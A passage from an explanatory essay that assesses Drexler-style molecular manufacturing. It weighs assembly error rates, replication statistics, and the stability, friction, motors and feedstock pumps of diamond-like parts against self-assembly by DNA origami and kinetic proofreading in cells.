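A missing atom deep inside a thick beam will hardly matter, so N in the formula should count only the placements that must be right. Phoenix applies this reasoning to an assembler designed by Merkle, a floating machine of about half a billion atoms inside a graphite sheath of 25 million atoms. A single hole in the sheath could let in contaminants and ruin the work inside, so the error rate must be below one in 25 million even if no other atom matters. But Phoenix expects that small parts and sliding surfaces may not tolerate a single misplaced atom, and he puts the requirement closer to one in a billion.

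Another option is to make the parts bigger. In *Reliability of nanocomputers*, Merkle (1991) wrote that the error rate of one in a trillion for Drexler's mechanical computers was only a design objective, and that doubling the size of the parts would make them stiffer and reduce errors. This works well for errors that occur while the computer runs. However, a solid part twice as large in every direction takes eight times as many placements, so it will contain eight times as many assembly errors. Making the parts larger is worthwhile only if they can tolerate these extra errors.

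### When one error causes another

Errors in mechanosynthesis are unlikely to be fully independent. The crowded last stage of the eight-atom pattern had the lowest yield, and Phoenix expects that a misplaced atom will probably make later placements fail too.

Clustering errors can increase the number of perfect parts. Suppose the parts contain one error each on average. If the errors are independent, 37% of the parts will be perfect. If they come in clusters of a hundred, only one part in a hundred will have any, and it will probably be malformed enough to spot easily. Clustering therefore helps a factory that discards bad blocks, provided the average stays the same, but it hurts a factory that relies on spares, because one event can disable both a machine and its replacement. Phoenix recognized this problem for radiation and suggested placing the spares farther apart if necessary.

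A damaged tool could cause the largest clusters of errors. If it went unnoticed, it might spoil every placement until someone replaced it. The CBN experiments can't show how often this would happen, because the operators use each carbon tool only once. A factory that reloads its tools would also have to test them regularly.

Proponents also rely on independence when they argue that mistakes in their designs won't matter much. Freitas and Merkle repeat Drexler's example of a machine with five subsystems and ten possible designs for each. If every design has an independent 50% chance of working, there is a 99.5% chance that every subsystem has at least one that works. But if all the designs depend on the same few reactions, they could all fail together. If there is a 50% chance that those reactions can never be made reliable, the machine's chance of working can't exceed 50%, however many designs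 there are. Freitas and Merkle reply that there are many alternative reactions and materials too, but experimenters have so far measured the yields of only a few.

### How many trials would prove it?

After n attempts without a failure, one can be 95% confident only that the error rate is below about 3/n. In the longest perfect record so far, Blue and colleagues removed silicon 163 times at two temperatures, so the error rate for that reaction is probably below about 2%. A reaction with a 1% error rate would still produce such a record about one time in five. There is no comparable run of successes for placing carbon.

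Experimenters would need about 4.3 million successes in a row to show that an error rate is below 7 in 10 million. At one trial per second, this would take 50 days, which is demanding but possible in principle. Showing that the rate is below one in 10^15 would require 3 × 10^15 successes in a row. At one trial per hour, that would take about 25 times the age of the universe. A single device performing a million operations per second would need 95 years, and a million such devices would need less than an hour. Experimenters could therefore measure a working factory's error rate quickly if they could detect the errors, but they cannot make that measurement before building one.

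A possible way round this is to test the reaction at a higher temperature, where failures are more common, and extrapolate. An error rate of one in 10^15 at 300 kelvin requires a 0.9 eV difference in barriers, and with that difference about nine attempts in a million should fail at 900 kelvin. A million trials at 900 kelvin would give enough failures to check the calculation, provided the tool and the surface survived. But the test would cover only errors caused by heat, which can't explain most of the failures measured so far.

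### Do copies of copies get worse?

Proponents argue that errors don't accumulate when machines build machines, because each new machine follows a stored design and so doesn't inherit its parent's misplaced atoms. The factory can also protect the design with ordinary error-correcting codes. Phoenix estimates that in a year, radiation would damage a given word of computer memory with a probability of 9 in 100 million, and damage it twice with a probability of about 8 in 10^15.

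This answers the photocopy objection, but a flawed parent could still be a worse builder. Suppose each machine makes c copies, each copy takes N placements, and a single error is fatal. The number of working machines grows only if c(1 − p)^N is greater than 1, or approximately

p < ln(c)/N

Merkle's floating assembler makes two copies and destroys itself to release them, so more than half of the copies must work for the population to grow. If each copy takes half a billion placements, the error rate must be below 1.4 in a billion. At one in a billion, 61% of the copies would work, and a thousandfold increase would take about 36 generations, instead of 10 if every copy worked.

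Having each machine make more copies helps little. In an account that Freitas and Merkle quote, Drexler assumed a replicator of a billion atoms that copies itself in about 1,000 seconds. If each machine makes two copies, the error rate must be below 0.7 in a billion. A hundred copies per machine would raise that limit only to about 5 in a billion, and a million copies to 14 in a billion.

The same formula suggests that gradual decline would be self-limiting. Suppose Drexler's replicator has an error rate of one in 10 billion, so that 90% of its copies work. If a flawed replicator made ten times as many errors, only 37% of its copies would work. If it made two copies, fewer than one would work on average, so the flaw would die out even if the copies inherited it. The main harm would be failed copies. However, a flaw that spoiled the replicator's products without affecting copying would not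 die out this way.

Proponents differ on how reliable copying has to be. Freitas and Merkle report that Drexler's "minimal" assembler of about 20 million atoms could tolerate one error in 100 million operations. If each atom takes one operation and every error is fatal, 82% of the copies would work. Elsewhere in their book, they want even the earliest systems to copy themselves successfully at least 99% of the time, which would require an error rate 20 times lower. They prefer small, separate replicators at this stage because a failed one does little harm to the rest, while a factory has to isolate or bypass a failed module.

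Freitas and Merkle's assembler design calls for discarding the whole machine after a single error. They acknowledge that this is feasible only while errors are rare. In a large enough machine, radiation damage becomes almost certain, and error detection and correction become necessary. They considered such strategies feasible but did not analyze them.

### Fatal or merely expensive?

A factory like Phoenix's would fail if its error rate stayed much above one in 10,000 after repairs, because most of its joints would be defective. Between one in 10,000 and one in a million, it might still work by making small blocks and testing all of them. Unless testing were very fast, it would take most of the time, and the factory could hardly copy itself in an hour, the speed that was supposed to keep costs low. From one in a million to one in a billion, errors would mostly mean more scrap and a need for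 spare machines. Blind self-copying of a machine with a billion atoms becomes practical only somewhat below one in a billion.

Drexler's calculated error rate of one in 10^15 is much lower than the proposal requires. The true rate could be 100,000 times higher and a factory might still work, though with more waste and more machinery for handling errors. Showing that his figure is too optimistic is therefore not enough to refute the proposal. But the measured error rate for carbon is still about 100,000 times too high for parts that take a million placements.

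## Would diamond-like machine parts hold their shape and run?

A factory that never misplaced an atom could still fail if its gears changed shape, stuck together or overheated. Richard Jones raised these problems in 2005, in six challenges posted on Soft Machines. He compared the list to a review he might write of a $50 million proposal to develop molecular nanotechnology. He said he would reject it but award $2 million for preliminary studies and ask the applicants to come back in two years.

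Two of the six challenges concern thermal noise and the route from today's laboratories to a factory. The other four concern whether the parts would keep their structure, whether they could move without too much friction, whether the motor would work, and whether the interior could stay clean. Jones didn't claim that any of these was insoluble. He had written in Physics World (2004) that he didn't think machines made of rigid materials contradicted any physical law, but he considered them the least likely route to advanced nanotechnology.

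### Why a gear might not stay a gear

A carbon atom inside diamond has four neighbours, but one at a freshly cut surface has fewer, which leaves it with a free bond. Surface atoms can often lower their energy by shifting and bonding to each other, a process called reconstruction. The paired silicon atoms in CBN's experiments are one example, and some faces of diamond reconstruct too. Small diamond clusters can change even more, and Jones pointed out that some are most stable with a coating of graphite-like carbon.

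The software that people used to design molecular gears treated a structure as stable if every atom had the right number of bonds and no bond was too distorted. Jones doubted that this rule holds for machine parts, which have a lot of surface for their size and often contain strained bonds. In a planetary gear that *Nanomedicine, Volume I* describes, the outer ring is a strained silicon shell capped with sulfur, and the gears are visibly bowed.

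A part can still be useful if a more stable arrangement exists. Diamond itself has slightly more energy than graphite at ordinary pressure, but it lasts for billions of years because its atoms would have to break strong bonds to rearrange. Chemists call such a structure metastable. Its lifetime depends on the energy barrier E between the two arrangements. Each place where a change could start will rearrange at a rate of roughly

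(kT/h) exp(−E/kT)

where h is Planck's constant. Suppose a gear has 10,000 such places and should have at most a 1% chance of changing in a year. At 300 kelvin the barrier has to be about 1.6 eV, less than half the energy of a carbon–carbon bond. That gear would last about a century on average. At 400 kelvin, the same gear would last about ten minutes.

Strain makes a change more likely because bent bonds store energy, so the atoms start closer to the top of the barrier. Cooling makes a change much less likely. At 77 kelvin, a barrier of 0.4 eV would be enough. Jones himself wrote on Soft Machines that he wouldn't rule out such machines working at 3 kelvin in ultra-high vacuum.

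Proponents prefer to cap the free bonds. Freitas and Merkle (2008), in *Research challenges for the diamondoid mechanosynthesis path to advanced nanotechnology*, replied to Jones that most nanodiamonds don't turn into graphite if their surfaces are properly capped. This is a good answer for compact shapes. Adamantane and its larger relatives are in effect hydrogen-capped specks of diamond, and they have survived in petroleum for millions of years. Jones didn't expect a limit on the number of atoms in a part, but he did expect constraints on shapes that depart from simple compact clusters. Thin rings and curved shells are such shapes.

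Capping also can't fully protect a part during construction, because the tool needs free bonds to build on. Each unfinished stage must also be stable. One reader of Jones's post argued that the dimer placements simulated by Peng and colleagues in 2006 had largely solved this problem. Jones welcomed the work but replied that nobody yet knew whether the rotors, cogs and gears were chemically stable, let alone the intermediate structures.

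Freitas and Merkle seem to agree that the question is open. In the Nanofactory Collaboration's *Remaining Technical Challenges for Achieving Positional Diamondoid Molecular Manufacturing and Diamondoid Nanofactories*, a list they last modified in 2024, they still ask whether small diamondoid parts rearrange, and call for quantum-chemical calculations to find out. They add that capping the surface again might reverse some rearrangements, and that others might be harmless, for example on a tool's handle.

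The list describes diamond's (110) face as the best-known surface that doesn't reconstruct, which makes it attractive to build on, but it may be less suitable for moving parts. *Development and application of a machine learning potential for diamond surfaces* (Pedretti and Righi, 2026) cites earlier calculations which found that carbon atoms come off this face more easily than off the other faces studied, and least easily off a reconstructed face.

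### Friction and heat

Friction turns orderly motion into heat. If every bond were a perfect spring, with a force proportional to its stretch, the vibrations in a machine could pass through one another without exchanging energy. Real bonds behave this way only when the stretch is small. When a moving part pushes atoms further, some of its energy becomes random vibration. Small machines have a lot of sliding surface for their volume, and Jones noted that friction and sticking already cause many micromachines to fail.

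He also wrote that the friction estimates in *Nanosystems* were "much too low" wherever one could compare them directly with molecular dynamics simulations. He cited a 1992 simulation of sliding diamond by Harrison and colleagues but gave no figures. The review *Computer Simulations of Friction, Lubrication and Wear* describes how the simulation slid two hydrogen-capped diamond surfaces over each other with their crystal patterns aligned. At higher loads, hydrogen atoms on opposite sides locked together and then suddenly slipped past each other, and such slips leave atoms vibrating.

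This is close to the worst case. When the patterns are aligned, all the surface atoms have to climb over the atoms facing them at once. If the patterns don't match, some atoms are climbing while others are descending, and the forces nearly cancel. Physicists call this very low friction superlubricity, and it is the proponents' main answer to Jones. The Nanofactory Collaboration's list cites experimental demonstrations with graphite and graphene. Freitas and Merkle had earlier cited an experiment by Cumings and Zettl in which nested carbon nanotubes slid almost without friction.

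Jones accepted that friction between clean diamond surfaces should be very low by everyday standards, particularly if their crystal patterns are unrelated. His comparison suggests that Drexler was too optimistic about some arrangements, but it doesn't show that a careful designer would run into the same friction. However, low friction between the sheets that make up graphite and nanotubes is only indirect evidence about diamond, because the atoms in those sheets have no free bonds to form with their neighbours.

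A bearing can also avoid sliding surfaces. Hogg, Moses and Allis (2017), in *Evaluating the Friction of Rotary Joints in Molecular Machines*, simulated a diamond rotor of 350 atoms held inside a diamond housing by one chemical bond at each end. Molecules can turn quite freely around single bonds, so the bonds serve as axles. The whole structure, which nobody can make yet, has 10,345 atoms. At 300 kelvin in a vacuum, its drag was about 120 times lower than that of nested nanotubes in the same kind of simulation.

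Their result allows a rough estimate of the heat. Drag increases in proportion to speed, so the heat increases with the square of the speed. About 5 × 10^18 of these structures would fit in a cubic centimetre. If each rotor turned a million times a second, together they would give off about 5 milliwatts, and at a billion turns a second, about 5 kilowatts. If they had the drag of nested nanotubes, they would give off nearly 600 kilowatts at the higher speed. According to the list of specifications that Rintamaki reproduces, *Nanosystems* claims a system of this size could get rid of about 100 kilowatts.

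So friction would probably limit a factory's speed before it made the factory impossible. The estimate is optimistic, though, because the simulated rotor did no work, and a useful bearing has to carry a load, which pushes its atoms harder. A hot spot would also make the parts less stable, as the ten-minute gear shows. Jones made this connection when he warned that even low friction could cause local heating.

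### Gears that weld themselves together

Several groups have simulated complete gears. Researchers at Caltech modelled two of Drexler and Merkle's planetary gears and a neon pump, each with up to 10,000 atoms, in *Molecular mechanics and molecular dynamics analysis of Drexler-Merkle gears and neon pump* (1998). Al Globus and Richard Jaffe at NASA explain in *NanoDesign* that they proposed carbon nanotube gears because straightforward extensions of existing laboratory methods could not make diamond-like parts. *The Molecular Dynamics of Carbon Nanotube Gears in He and Ne Atomspheres* reports that in NASA's simulations the nanotube gears worked well in a vacuum below 1,000 kelvin.

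The Foresight Institute's *differential gear simulated drexler joins nanorex* reports that the software company Nanorex later simulated a differential gear, which reached 60 billion turns a second after 65 picoseconds. If the gear sped up steadily, it had turned about twice by then.

Freitas and Merkle cited the Caltech and NASA work as evidence that such devices should run well even above their design speeds. But the Caltech and Nanorex simulations used the usual force formulas, which can't model chemical reactions between gears, so they couldn't reveal one of the most likely ways the gears could fail.

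*Effect of Lubricants on the Rotational Transmission between Solid-State Gears* (Lin, Heinze and colleagues, 2021) describes a more recent simulation that allowed for chemical reactions. It modelled two six-toothed diamond gears, each about 12 nanometres across and 2 nanometres thick, in a liquid hydrocarbon at 400 kelvin, using six speeds and four distances between the gears. In 15 of the 24 runs, carbon atoms on one gear bonded to carbon atoms on the other, although the driving gear turned less than a fifth of a revolution in each run. This usually happened when one pair of teeth was taking over from another and squeezed the lubricant out of the gap. In one run the driving gear kept turning after the gears had bonded, and atoms came off its teeth.

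Lin and colleagues' result applies to bare diamond gears, which a proponent would say nobody wants to run. It doesn't count against gears capped with surface groups, but it shows how much depends on the caps, which would have to prevent bonding and still let the gears mesh. Lin and colleagues left finding such groups to future studies.

Experience with ordinary diamond coatings supports this. Pedretti and Righi note that diamond slides with very little friction and wear in humid air, but both increase markedly in dry conditions or a vacuum. In humid air, water and oxygen molecules split on the surface and cap its free bonds. Without these caps, bare carbon atoms bond to the opposite surface, which is the first step towards pulling the diamond apart atom by atom. In Pedretti and Righi's simulations of diamond sliding over silicon nitride at pressures of 0.1 to 23 gigapascals, friction increased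 in proportion to the number of bonds between the two materials, as long as the sliding stayed at the boundary between them.

Drexler's factory has to exclude water and oxygen because they would spoil its tools, but these molecules repair rubbing diamond in air. Real coatings are much rougher than the proposed parts, and the opposite surface in these simulations was a different material, so the factory's gears might lose their caps far less often. The factory might also be able to keep its gears in separate housings with a little hydrogen gas. Freitas and Merkle already assume sealed housings for the gears of medical nanorobots, but to keep out particles that would jam them.

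Pedretti and Righi's method could also help settle the question. They trained a machine-learning model on some 30,000 quantum-mechanical calculations, and it can simulate bonds breaking much faster than density functional theory can. On 80 graphics processors, it can simulate a million atoms for a million steps in a day, which is up to about a nanosecond of motion. A million atoms is enough for a complete gear with its mounting. The model covers carbon, hydrogen, nitrogen, oxygen and silicon, but not the sulfur in the planetary gear, and they did not train it on diamond sliding against diamond. It also gets some energy barriers wrong by a few tenths of an electronvolt, enough to make a predicted lifetime wrong by a factor of thousands.

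### A motor that exists only in outline

*Nanosystems* proposes an electrostatic motor, which Jones compares to a Van de Graaff generator running backwards. The generator uses mechanical work to carry charge against an electric force. In the motor, the electric force turns the rotor by pulling charges on its rim from one side to the other. The rotor picks up these charges through electrical contact between materials that hold their electrons with different strengths.

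Jones called the design very ingenious but found more and more difficulties as he thought about how to build it. Drexler gave only a broad outline and didn't specify the materials. Metal surfaces tend to rearrange, and two clean ones stick together when they touch. The design avoids contact by leaving a gap that electrons cross by tunnelling. The gap has to be very precise because, as in a scanning tunnelling microscope, the current drops about tenfold for every extra 0.1 nanometres.

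Thermal motion may be a smaller problem than a constant error in the gap. If a mounting with a stiffness of 10 N/m holds the rim, thermal motion spreads the rim's position by 0.02 nanometres, which changes the current by a factor of about 1.6 from moment to moment. Averaged over many vibrations, the current is only about a tenth higher than across a fixed gap. But if the gap is always 0.3 nanometres too wide, the motor gets a thousandth of the intended current, and if it is too narrow by the same amount, the surfaces may touch and stick.

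At the claimed performance, the motors would also have to waste very little energy. *Nanosystems* gives a power density above 10^15 watts per cubic metre, so a cubic centimetre of motors would convert a gigawatt, as much as a large power station produces. If they lost one part in ten thousand as heat, they would give off 100 kilowatts, the most Drexler thought a system of that size could get rid of. A factory would need only a tiny volume of motors, so these figures don't contradict each other, but nobody can estimate the losses from an outline.

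In its list, the Nanofactory Collaboration accepts the criticism and calls for a detailed design, with simulations of at least the key components. It suggests replacing the metal with doped diamond or metallic forms of graphene. Jones argued that proponents face a dilemma, because they need very few basic reactions to keep assembly simple, but one material can hardly do everything a machine has to do. Christine of the Foresight Institute replied in *Debate with "Soft Machines" continues* that nothing requires a factory to use only one material. That is true, but every additional material needs its own reactions, each with its own error rate.

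The motor is probably the easiest of the four problems to work around. One of Jones's readers suggested a simpler electrostatic device that moves a lever between two positions, and another suggested powering early systems with lasers. These might not reach the power density in *Nanosystems*, but a slower factory wouldn't need it.

### Letting the feedstock in

The factory has to take in a steady stream of acetylene or a similar gas without letting in water or oxygen. Jones asked for a pump made of rigid materials that would exclude both with 100% efficiency. The pumps in living cells, which are the proponents' main evidence, don't meet that standard.

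A cell's calcium pump works because calcium binds to it more strongly than sodium does. Thermal motion occasionally lets the wrong ion bind, so the pump's selectivity is statistical. The cell can tolerate these mistakes because it contains both kinds of ion and the pump can keep working to correct the balance. Cell pumps are evidence that molecules can sort other molecules, but they have water on both sides, and none of them keeps a space dry.

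A stiff pump would be subject to the same statistics. Water is smaller than acetylene, so a pocket that fits acetylene also fits water, and the pump must select acetylene by binding it more strongly. At room temperature, a binding energy difference of 0.18 eV would favour acetylene by about a thousand to one if the two molecules were equally common in the feed. We can't tell from the Caltech researchers' neon pump whether this is achievable, because neon is a single inert atom.

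Industrial filters wouldn't meet it either, because thermodynamics forbids perfect separation and real membranes clog, as Jones pointed out. He was right that separation can't be perfect, since the energy needed to expel each remaining molecule grows without limit as fewer remain, but it grows slowly. When water is 10^15 times scarcer inside a chamber than outside, pushing out a water molecule takes at least 0.9 eV, which a factory could easily supply.

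A factory could also tolerate some contamination. A kilogram of carbon requires about 2.5 × 10^25 molecules of acetylene. Suppose one molecule in a million in the feed is a contaminant, and three pumping stages in a row each let through one contaminant in a thousand. About 25 billion contaminants would then reach the interior per kilogram. If each one disabled one of the factory's 5 × 10^15 arms, a factory making a kilogram every 10,000 seconds would lose about 1.6% of its arms in a year. Spare arms could replace those, and a fourth stage would reduce the loss a thousandfold.

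Staged filters are therefore convincing in principle, but they work less well against a contaminant that binds almost as strongly as acetylene, because it would pass through every stage almost as easily. The Nanofactory Collaboration has also relaxed the target slightly, from Jones's 100% to "nearly 100%". Its list still includes the need for a detailed pump design, including the binding sites and drive mechanism.

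### What experiments could test first

Nobody has built a diamond-like gear, bearing, motor or selective pump, so all the direct evidence comes from calculation. In an interview that the Foresight Institute reprinted around 2014, Jones said that Nanorex's software had brought some progress on stability, thermal noise and friction, but that this seemed to have stopped around 2008. He knew of no progress on the motor or the pump. James Lewis, who wrote the Foresight Institute's commentary, agreed that the issues Jones had raised remained "largely unanswered". Later simulations by Hogg, Lin and Pedretti and their colleagues have added evidence on friction and bonding, but the published literature still shows no progress on the motor or the pump.

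Some of these questions can be tested before anyone builds a factory. An atomic force microscope with a diamond tip can measure the friction and wear of capped diamond in a vacuum, with the crystal patterns aligned or mismatched. The Nanofactory Collaboration also suggests looking for ready-made parts among the diamond-like molecules in petroleum, which could show how compact pieces behave when they rub together or heat up. Strained rings and shells are more doubtful, and testing them would require making one first, which is still far beyond CBN's flat patterns of up to eighteen carbon atoms.

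## Does self-assembly in liquid work better at scale?

Living cells build intricate molecular machines in warm water, without a vacuum, stiff arms or diamond. Much of this happens through self-assembly, in which molecules drift about, stick together weakly, separate again and end up in a low-energy arrangement. Richard Jones and some other sceptics consider self-assembly a much more promising way to build at this scale than Drexler's machinery. In *Challenges in Soft Nanotechnology*, Jones (2009) calls cell biology "nanotechnology that works".

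### Parts that find their own places

A programmable arm follows instructions about where to put each part. In pure self-assembly nothing outside the parts guides them, so, as Jones points out, the molecules have to contain all the information needed to make the structure. DNA is good at this because a strand pairs most strongly with its complementary strand, so a designer can decide which parts will join by choosing their sequences.

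The best-known method is DNA origami, which Paul Rothemund introduced at Caltech in 2006. It uses one long strand, the scaffold, which usually comes from a virus and has about 7,249 nucleotides (the units of DNA). According to *DNA Origami and Its Applications in Synthetic Biology*, more than 200 short "staple" strands fold the scaffold into shape, each by pairing with separate stretches of it and pulling them together. In *Small Machines*, McEuen (2012) describes mixing the strands, heating the mixture and letting it cool. Rothemund made smiley faces this way "by the billions".

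The thermal motion that makes Drexler's arm jitter also carries the staples to the scaffold, so no machine has to. A short DNA strand in water takes about 2 milliseconds to diffuse a thousandth of a millimetre, and at typical concentrations a matching staple reaches and binds a given site on the scaffold within about ten seconds. All the sites on all the scaffolds fill in parallel. A strand that short needs about half an hour to diffuse a millimetre, but stirring moves strands over such distances faster.

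### Why wrong pieces fall off

A wrong piece usually binds less strongly than the right one, so heat shakes it loose sooner. The rate formula for rearrangements in a diamond gear, (kT/h) exp(−E/kT), also gives an estimate of how long a piece held by an energy E stays attached. The estimate is rough because it ignores the extra freedom that a flexible molecule gains when it comes loose.

| Energy holding the piece | Average time before it falls off at 300 K |
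|---|---|
| 0.4 eV | 1 microsecond |
| 0.6 eV | 2 milliseconds |
| 0.8 eV | 4 seconds |
| 1.0 eV | 3 hours |
| 3.6 eV (a carbon–carbon bond) | 10^40 years |

Self-assembly works in the upper part of this table. The pieces must bind strongly enough to hold together but weakly enough for misplaced ones to detach. Heating the mixture and cooling it slowly widens the range of binding strengths that work. At first the mixture is so hot that almost nothing stays bound. As it cools, the strongest pairings become stable first, and these are usually the intended ones. In the finished structure, each piece has many weak bonds to its neighbours, which together hold it far more firmly than a single bond could.

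A carbon dimer on diamond is at the other end of the table. If a tool puts it in the wrong place, it stays there until another tool removes it. Mechanosynthesis therefore has to get each placement right the first time or detect and repair the mistake, while many mistakes in liquid self-assembly correct themselves without being detected.

This correction has a limit, however. If right and wrong pieces are equally common and arrive equally fast, and the wrong one binds less strongly by an energy E, the ratio of wrong to right pieces at equilibrium is

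f = exp(−E/kT)

This formula also applied to competing reactions in mechanosynthesis, and waiting longer does not reduce the errors. Weak bonds raise the minimum error rate, because two weakly bound pieces can't differ much in energy. With a difference of 0.12 eV, one piece in a hundred will be wrong.

### Checking twice

Cells do better than this limit through a mechanism that John Hopfield and Jacques Ninio independently described in the 1970s, which Hopfield called kinetic proofreading. A cell can use the same small energy difference for two checks if it uses energy between them.

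In the first check, right and wrong pieces bind and fall off until their ratio is 1 to f. The cell then spends energy to convert whatever is bound into a second state, at the same rate for right and wrong pieces. From this state a piece can either join the product permanently, at a rate m, or fall off. A right piece falls off at a rate k and a wrong one at the faster rate k/f. Their chances of joining are

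m/(m + k) for a right piece, and m/(m + k/f) for a wrong one

If joining is much slower than falling off, m is small compared with k, and a wrong piece's chance is f times that of a right piece. The first check had already reduced the wrong pieces by the same factor, so the final error is

f × f = exp(−2E/kT)

An error rate of one in a hundred falls to one in ten thousand, even though the cell can't tell the pieces apart any better than before. *Stochastic Simulation to Visualize Gene Expression and Error Correction in Living Cells* (2018) describes the second state as an independent second chance to reject a wrong piece that happened to stay bound too long.

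The energy makes the step between the checks effectively one-way. Without it, pieces could enter the second state straight from the liquid and avoid the first check, and the final error ratio would return to f however many steps there were. The derivation in *Thermodynamic Bounds on Symmetry Breaking in Linear and Catalytic Biochemical Systems* (2022) gives an error of f with no energy supply and f² only in the limit of unlimited energy. Ribosomes, which make proteins, use a fuel molecule called GTP for this step. According to *A recent intermezzo at the Ribosome Club*, bacteria keep the ratio of GTP to its spent form about a billion times higher than it would be at equilibrium. That corresponds to roughly half an electronvolt per molecule, which limits accuracy even if the ribosome checks many times.

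Proofreading also wastes time and good pieces. Suppose f is one in a hundred. If pieces join as fast as right ones fall off, the cell rejects half the right pieces and makes one error in about 5,000. If joining is ten times slower, the error rate falls to one in 9,100, but the cell rejects ten of every eleven right pieces and uses energy on each attempt. *Nonequilibrium Theory for Molecular Machine Design* argues that speed, accuracy and energy use need not always trade off, and that real proofreading networks have evolved close to the best possible performance.

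### How accurate are cells?

A ribosome selects among amino acids that arrive on carrier molecules. The right and nearly right carriers differ in binding by only one or two hydrogen bonds, and the nearly right ones are more numerous. *Many will enter, few will win* estimates that binding alone would therefore give an error rate above 5%. For half of all 300-amino-acid chains to be free of mistakes, the error rate must be below about 0.2% per amino acid.

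The measured error rate for making proteins is about one in 10,000, according to *Kinetic Proofreading Can Enhance Specificity in a Nonenzymatic DNA Strand Displacement Network*. At that rate, 97% of such chains come out perfect. To cut the error rate from 5% to one in 10,000 with a single extra check, the ribosome would have to reject wrong pieces at least 500 times as readily as right ones, which would take an energy difference of about 0.16 eV.

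DNA copying is far more accurate. *Nonequilibrium Thermodynamics in Biochemical Systems and Its Application* gives an error rate of one in 10,000 to one in 100,000 from the difference in binding alone, compared with about one in a billion in the cells of plants, animals and fungi. Squaring the binding-only rates gives one in 100 million to one in 10 billion, so the simple theory roughly predicts the rate in cells. The agreement is partly luck, because cells also have separate enzymes that find and repair mismatches in the new strand.

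These measured rates are much better than the 6.8% that CBN measured for carbon on silicon. One in a billion is also close to the error rate that a machine of a billion atoms would need to copy itself without checking for mistakes. But when a cell copies DNA, the old strand stays next to the new one, so an enzyme can find a mistake by looking for a pair that doesn't fit, whereas a carbon atom in diamond has no partner to check it against.

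A factory could also proofread wherever pieces bind reversibly, since proofreading doesn't require a living cell. The work that gives the error rate for proteins also describes a proofreading network of DNA strands that contains no enzymes. Drexler's staged pumps proofread the feedstock in essentially the same way, with each stage using energy to apply the same selectivity again. The final placement is harder to proofread because a fragment that has bonded to the surface won't fall off to be checked again. The factory would have to check the tool before contact and inspect the site afterwards.

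### One tube and 5 × 10^15 arms

Drexler's factory would need about 5 × 10^15 arms, each placing a million atoms per second, to assemble a kilogram of diamond in 10,000 seconds. Chemists routinely work with much larger numbers of molecules, though that many arms sounds absurd to anyone who works with a single microscope tip.

A tenth of a millilitre of DNA origami at 10 nanomolar, a common concentration for this work, contains about 6 × 10^11 structures if every scaffold folds. Less than a litre of the same liquid would contain as many structures as the diamond factory needs arms. If 200 staples attach to each scaffold within 10,000 seconds, the tenth of a millilitre averages 12 billion attachments per second, and matching that rate would take 12,000 of Drexler's machines at full speed. A microscope operator who needed 20 minutes for each placement would take more than four billion years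 to match the total number of attachments.

The comparison makes the tube look better than it is in two ways. All the origami in it would weigh about 5 micrograms, and making a kilogram would take about 20,000 litres of liquid. The staples' atoms are also already bonded before they go into the tube, usually because a company has synthesized the DNA one nucleotide at a time. Self-assembly only arranges the staples, whereas Drexler's machines would also have to form the bonds.

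DNA origami also doesn't make copies of itself, so someone has to buy or grow twice as much DNA to double the output. Drexler's proposal gets its low cost from machines that build more machines, and in liquid only living cells do that at present. In 2009 Jones called lifelike self-replication "quite out of reach" for any synthetic system. McEuen says researchers at the J. Craig Venter Institute spent more than a decade and tens of millions of dollars on a bacterium with a synthetic genome, which they announced in 2010. They still had to put the genome into an existing bacterium whose own genome they had removed.

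### What comes out of the tube

The cost depends mainly on the DNA. *Reusing excess staple oligonucleotides for economical production of DNA origami* explains that researchers add more staples than the scaffolds can use, so that nearly every site fills. Most of the surplus is wasted, which is especially expensive when the staples have chemical attachments, as they often do in medical work. Reusing leftover staples is one remedy. Scaffolds are also getting cheaper. *Bioproduction of ∼10 knt single-stranded DNA for constructing large DNA origami structures* reports that bacteria can produce scaffolds of about 10,000 nucleotides with roughly ten times the yield of earlier methods. After the initial genetic engineering, the main costs are the growth medium and a helper virus.

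Those scaffolds are only about 40% longer than the standard one. A much longer scaffold tends to pair with itself and fold badly, and it costs more, according to *Tools For Building Artificial Biological Nanostructures*. Designers therefore make larger structures by folding separate pieces of origami and then letting them join. Drexler's factory would also join small blocks into large ones, and in both cases a few bad joints can spoil the whole structure.

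*Modular programming of interaction and geometric specificity* (2025) describes a set of DNA rings that show this difficulty. Of the rings that closed completely, 21% had five-fold symmetry, which was not intended. The joints between the pieces are flexible, and their angle varies according to the same kind of spring formula that governs Drexler's arm. With the stiffness used in the paper's model, the spread is about 12 degrees, which is also the difference between the corner angles of a regular pentagon and a regular hexagon. A ring with the wrong number of pieces can therefore close with little strain, and once closed, it has no loose ends that would reveal the error. Because the wrong ring is almost as stable as the right one, reversible binding doesn't reliably correct it.

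The count of 21% also leaves out every ring that never closed. The rings in *The polyhedral structure underlying programmable self-assembly* (2025), also made from many pieces of DNA origami, had a yield of only about 0.2% by one estimate. They were so scarce that they were barely visible on a gel, which sorts structures by size, even with the contrast adjusted. Some assemblies also grew past the intended shape because their joints bent out of the plane.

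Low yields matter less in a tube than in a factory because failed assemblies float separately from successful ones. A tube with hundreds of billions of pieces can still produce many good rings at a 0.2% yield, and researchers can often separate them easily by size. Sorting doesn't help with a single large object, because a bad piece stays in it.

Large numbers also make a mixture's yield less vulnerable to chance. *Stochastic Yield Catastrophe in Delay-Facilitated Self-Assembly* (2026), a theoretical study, finds that random fluctuations can drastically reduce the yield when only a few copies of a structure form. As a simple illustration, suppose each structure needs twenty different parts, and a tiny compartment receives a random number of each part, averaging ten. The scarcest part limits the output, so the compartment can complete only four or five structures on average, not ten. With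 an average of a million copies of each part, the same effect reduces output by only about 0.2%. Dividing a liter of well-mixed liquid into tiny wet factories would therefore lose this advantage. The study similarly finds that dividing the assembly into compartments helps when many structures are wanted but can hurt when there are few.

Protein assemblies have gone further towards mass production, because cells can make the parts. In 2022 South Korea approved a COVID-19 vaccine built on a designed protein particle of 120 subunits, which forms when manufacturers mix two kinds of component. These repeat to form a symmetrical shell, so its designers needed far less information than they would for an irregular machine. The vaccine is good evidence that designed self-assembly can make a useful product in bulk, but it provides little evidence about the yield of more complicated protein structures.

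### Soft arms and wobbly joints

Self-assembled products keep the weak bonds that let them assemble. Jones describes soft matter as material whose typical interactions are comparable in strength to thermal energy, so a small change in acidity, salt or temperature can rearrange it. This is useful in a sensor or a capsule that has to open inside the body, but bad in a machine tool. Typical DNA origami falls apart above about 50 °C, and most proteins unfold well below the boiling point of water.

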